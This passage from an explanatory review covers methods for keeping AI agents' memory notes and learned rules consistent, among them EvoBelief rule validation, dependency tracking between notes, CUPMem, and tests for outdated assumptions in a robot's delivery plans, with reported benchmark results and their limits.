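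The observation that prompted a rule isn't enough to validate it, and successes that result from using the rule don't count as new support. This prevents one kind of double counting. A test counts only if the agent observes that the rule's condition holds. The agent in the previous section that blamed slippery objects couldn't observe slipperiness, so it couldn't have validated its rule this way.

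On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, EvoBelief's learned rules raised the success rate from 42.5 to 66.4 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8 to 76.1 per cent with GPT-5.4. EvoBelief had a smaller advantage over another learning method when all the agents could also look up earlier actions and results. With GPT-5.4, it scored 76.9 per cent and the other method 72.4 per cent. In a simulated laboratory where the agent had to discover numerical laws, EvoBelief completed 83.3 per cent of the normal tasks and 58.3 per cent of the harder ones, while the other methods completed none.

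EvoBelief revises the world model's rules. It can still validate a false rule if the same unnoticed cause affects every test. If a cleaner is holding a door open each time the robot tests it, the robot may conclude that the door never closes by itself. The system also checks only the rules it has written down, so the language model's other general beliefs remain unchecked in its weights.

### Recording what each note depends on

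Researchers have revived truth maintenance to manage agents' notes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that links each note to the notes it supports. When new evidence replaces a note, the system marks the notes that depend on it as either needing a check or historical. It also warns the model if a question assumes an outdated fact. The system answered 99 per cent of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the best alternative.

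The researchers supplied the links themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a system can find them in ordinary text. Most of the gain came from the warnings. When changes did not spread from note to note, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance. Each case had only six old notes, so the model usually received the new evidence anyway. A system that let the model rewrite its notes answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the old facts.

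Alternatively, the agent can record the links when it reaches a conclusion. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything, with 37 per cent fewer checks in its main test. The method protects a conclusion only to the extent that the agent recorded the reasons for it.

When a new observation arrives, CUPMem, the system in the last row of the STALE table, compares it with older notes and marks the outdated ones. It also searches related subjects, so news of a broken leg can lead it to the note about cycling. This supplies the consistency check that LightMem lacked. But correct notes don't guarantee a correct plan, since CUPMem gave a suitable answer to only 37.5 per cent of practical questions.

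### Finding assumptions that an answer never mentions

A plan can rest on an outdated belief without stating it. If the robot's model writes "leave at 11:40 and deliver by noon", the plan may look reasonable even though its timing assumes that door 12 is open. Sun and He found that programs that check a draft's claims often miss such assumptions. The programs caught 44 to 100 per cent of outdated beliefs when the draft stated them or the question assumed them, but only 6 to 38 per cent in open-ended answers. The 38 per cent came from GPT-5.5.

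In their remedy, the checker goes through each change in the notes and tests whether the draft fits the new fact. A programmer can test the whole agent in a similar way by running the same delivery twice, once with door 12 open and once with it closed, and comparing the plans. If the route and arrival time are identical, the agent hasn't used the observation, even if it correctly reports that the door is closed.

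Retraction also needs two tests. In the first, the programmer withdraws the only report that the door is open, and the robot should stop relying on the door. In the second, the programmer withdraws the same report but leaves an independent one in place, and the robot should go on using the door. An agent that always keeps its conclusion, or always drops it, will fail one of the tests.
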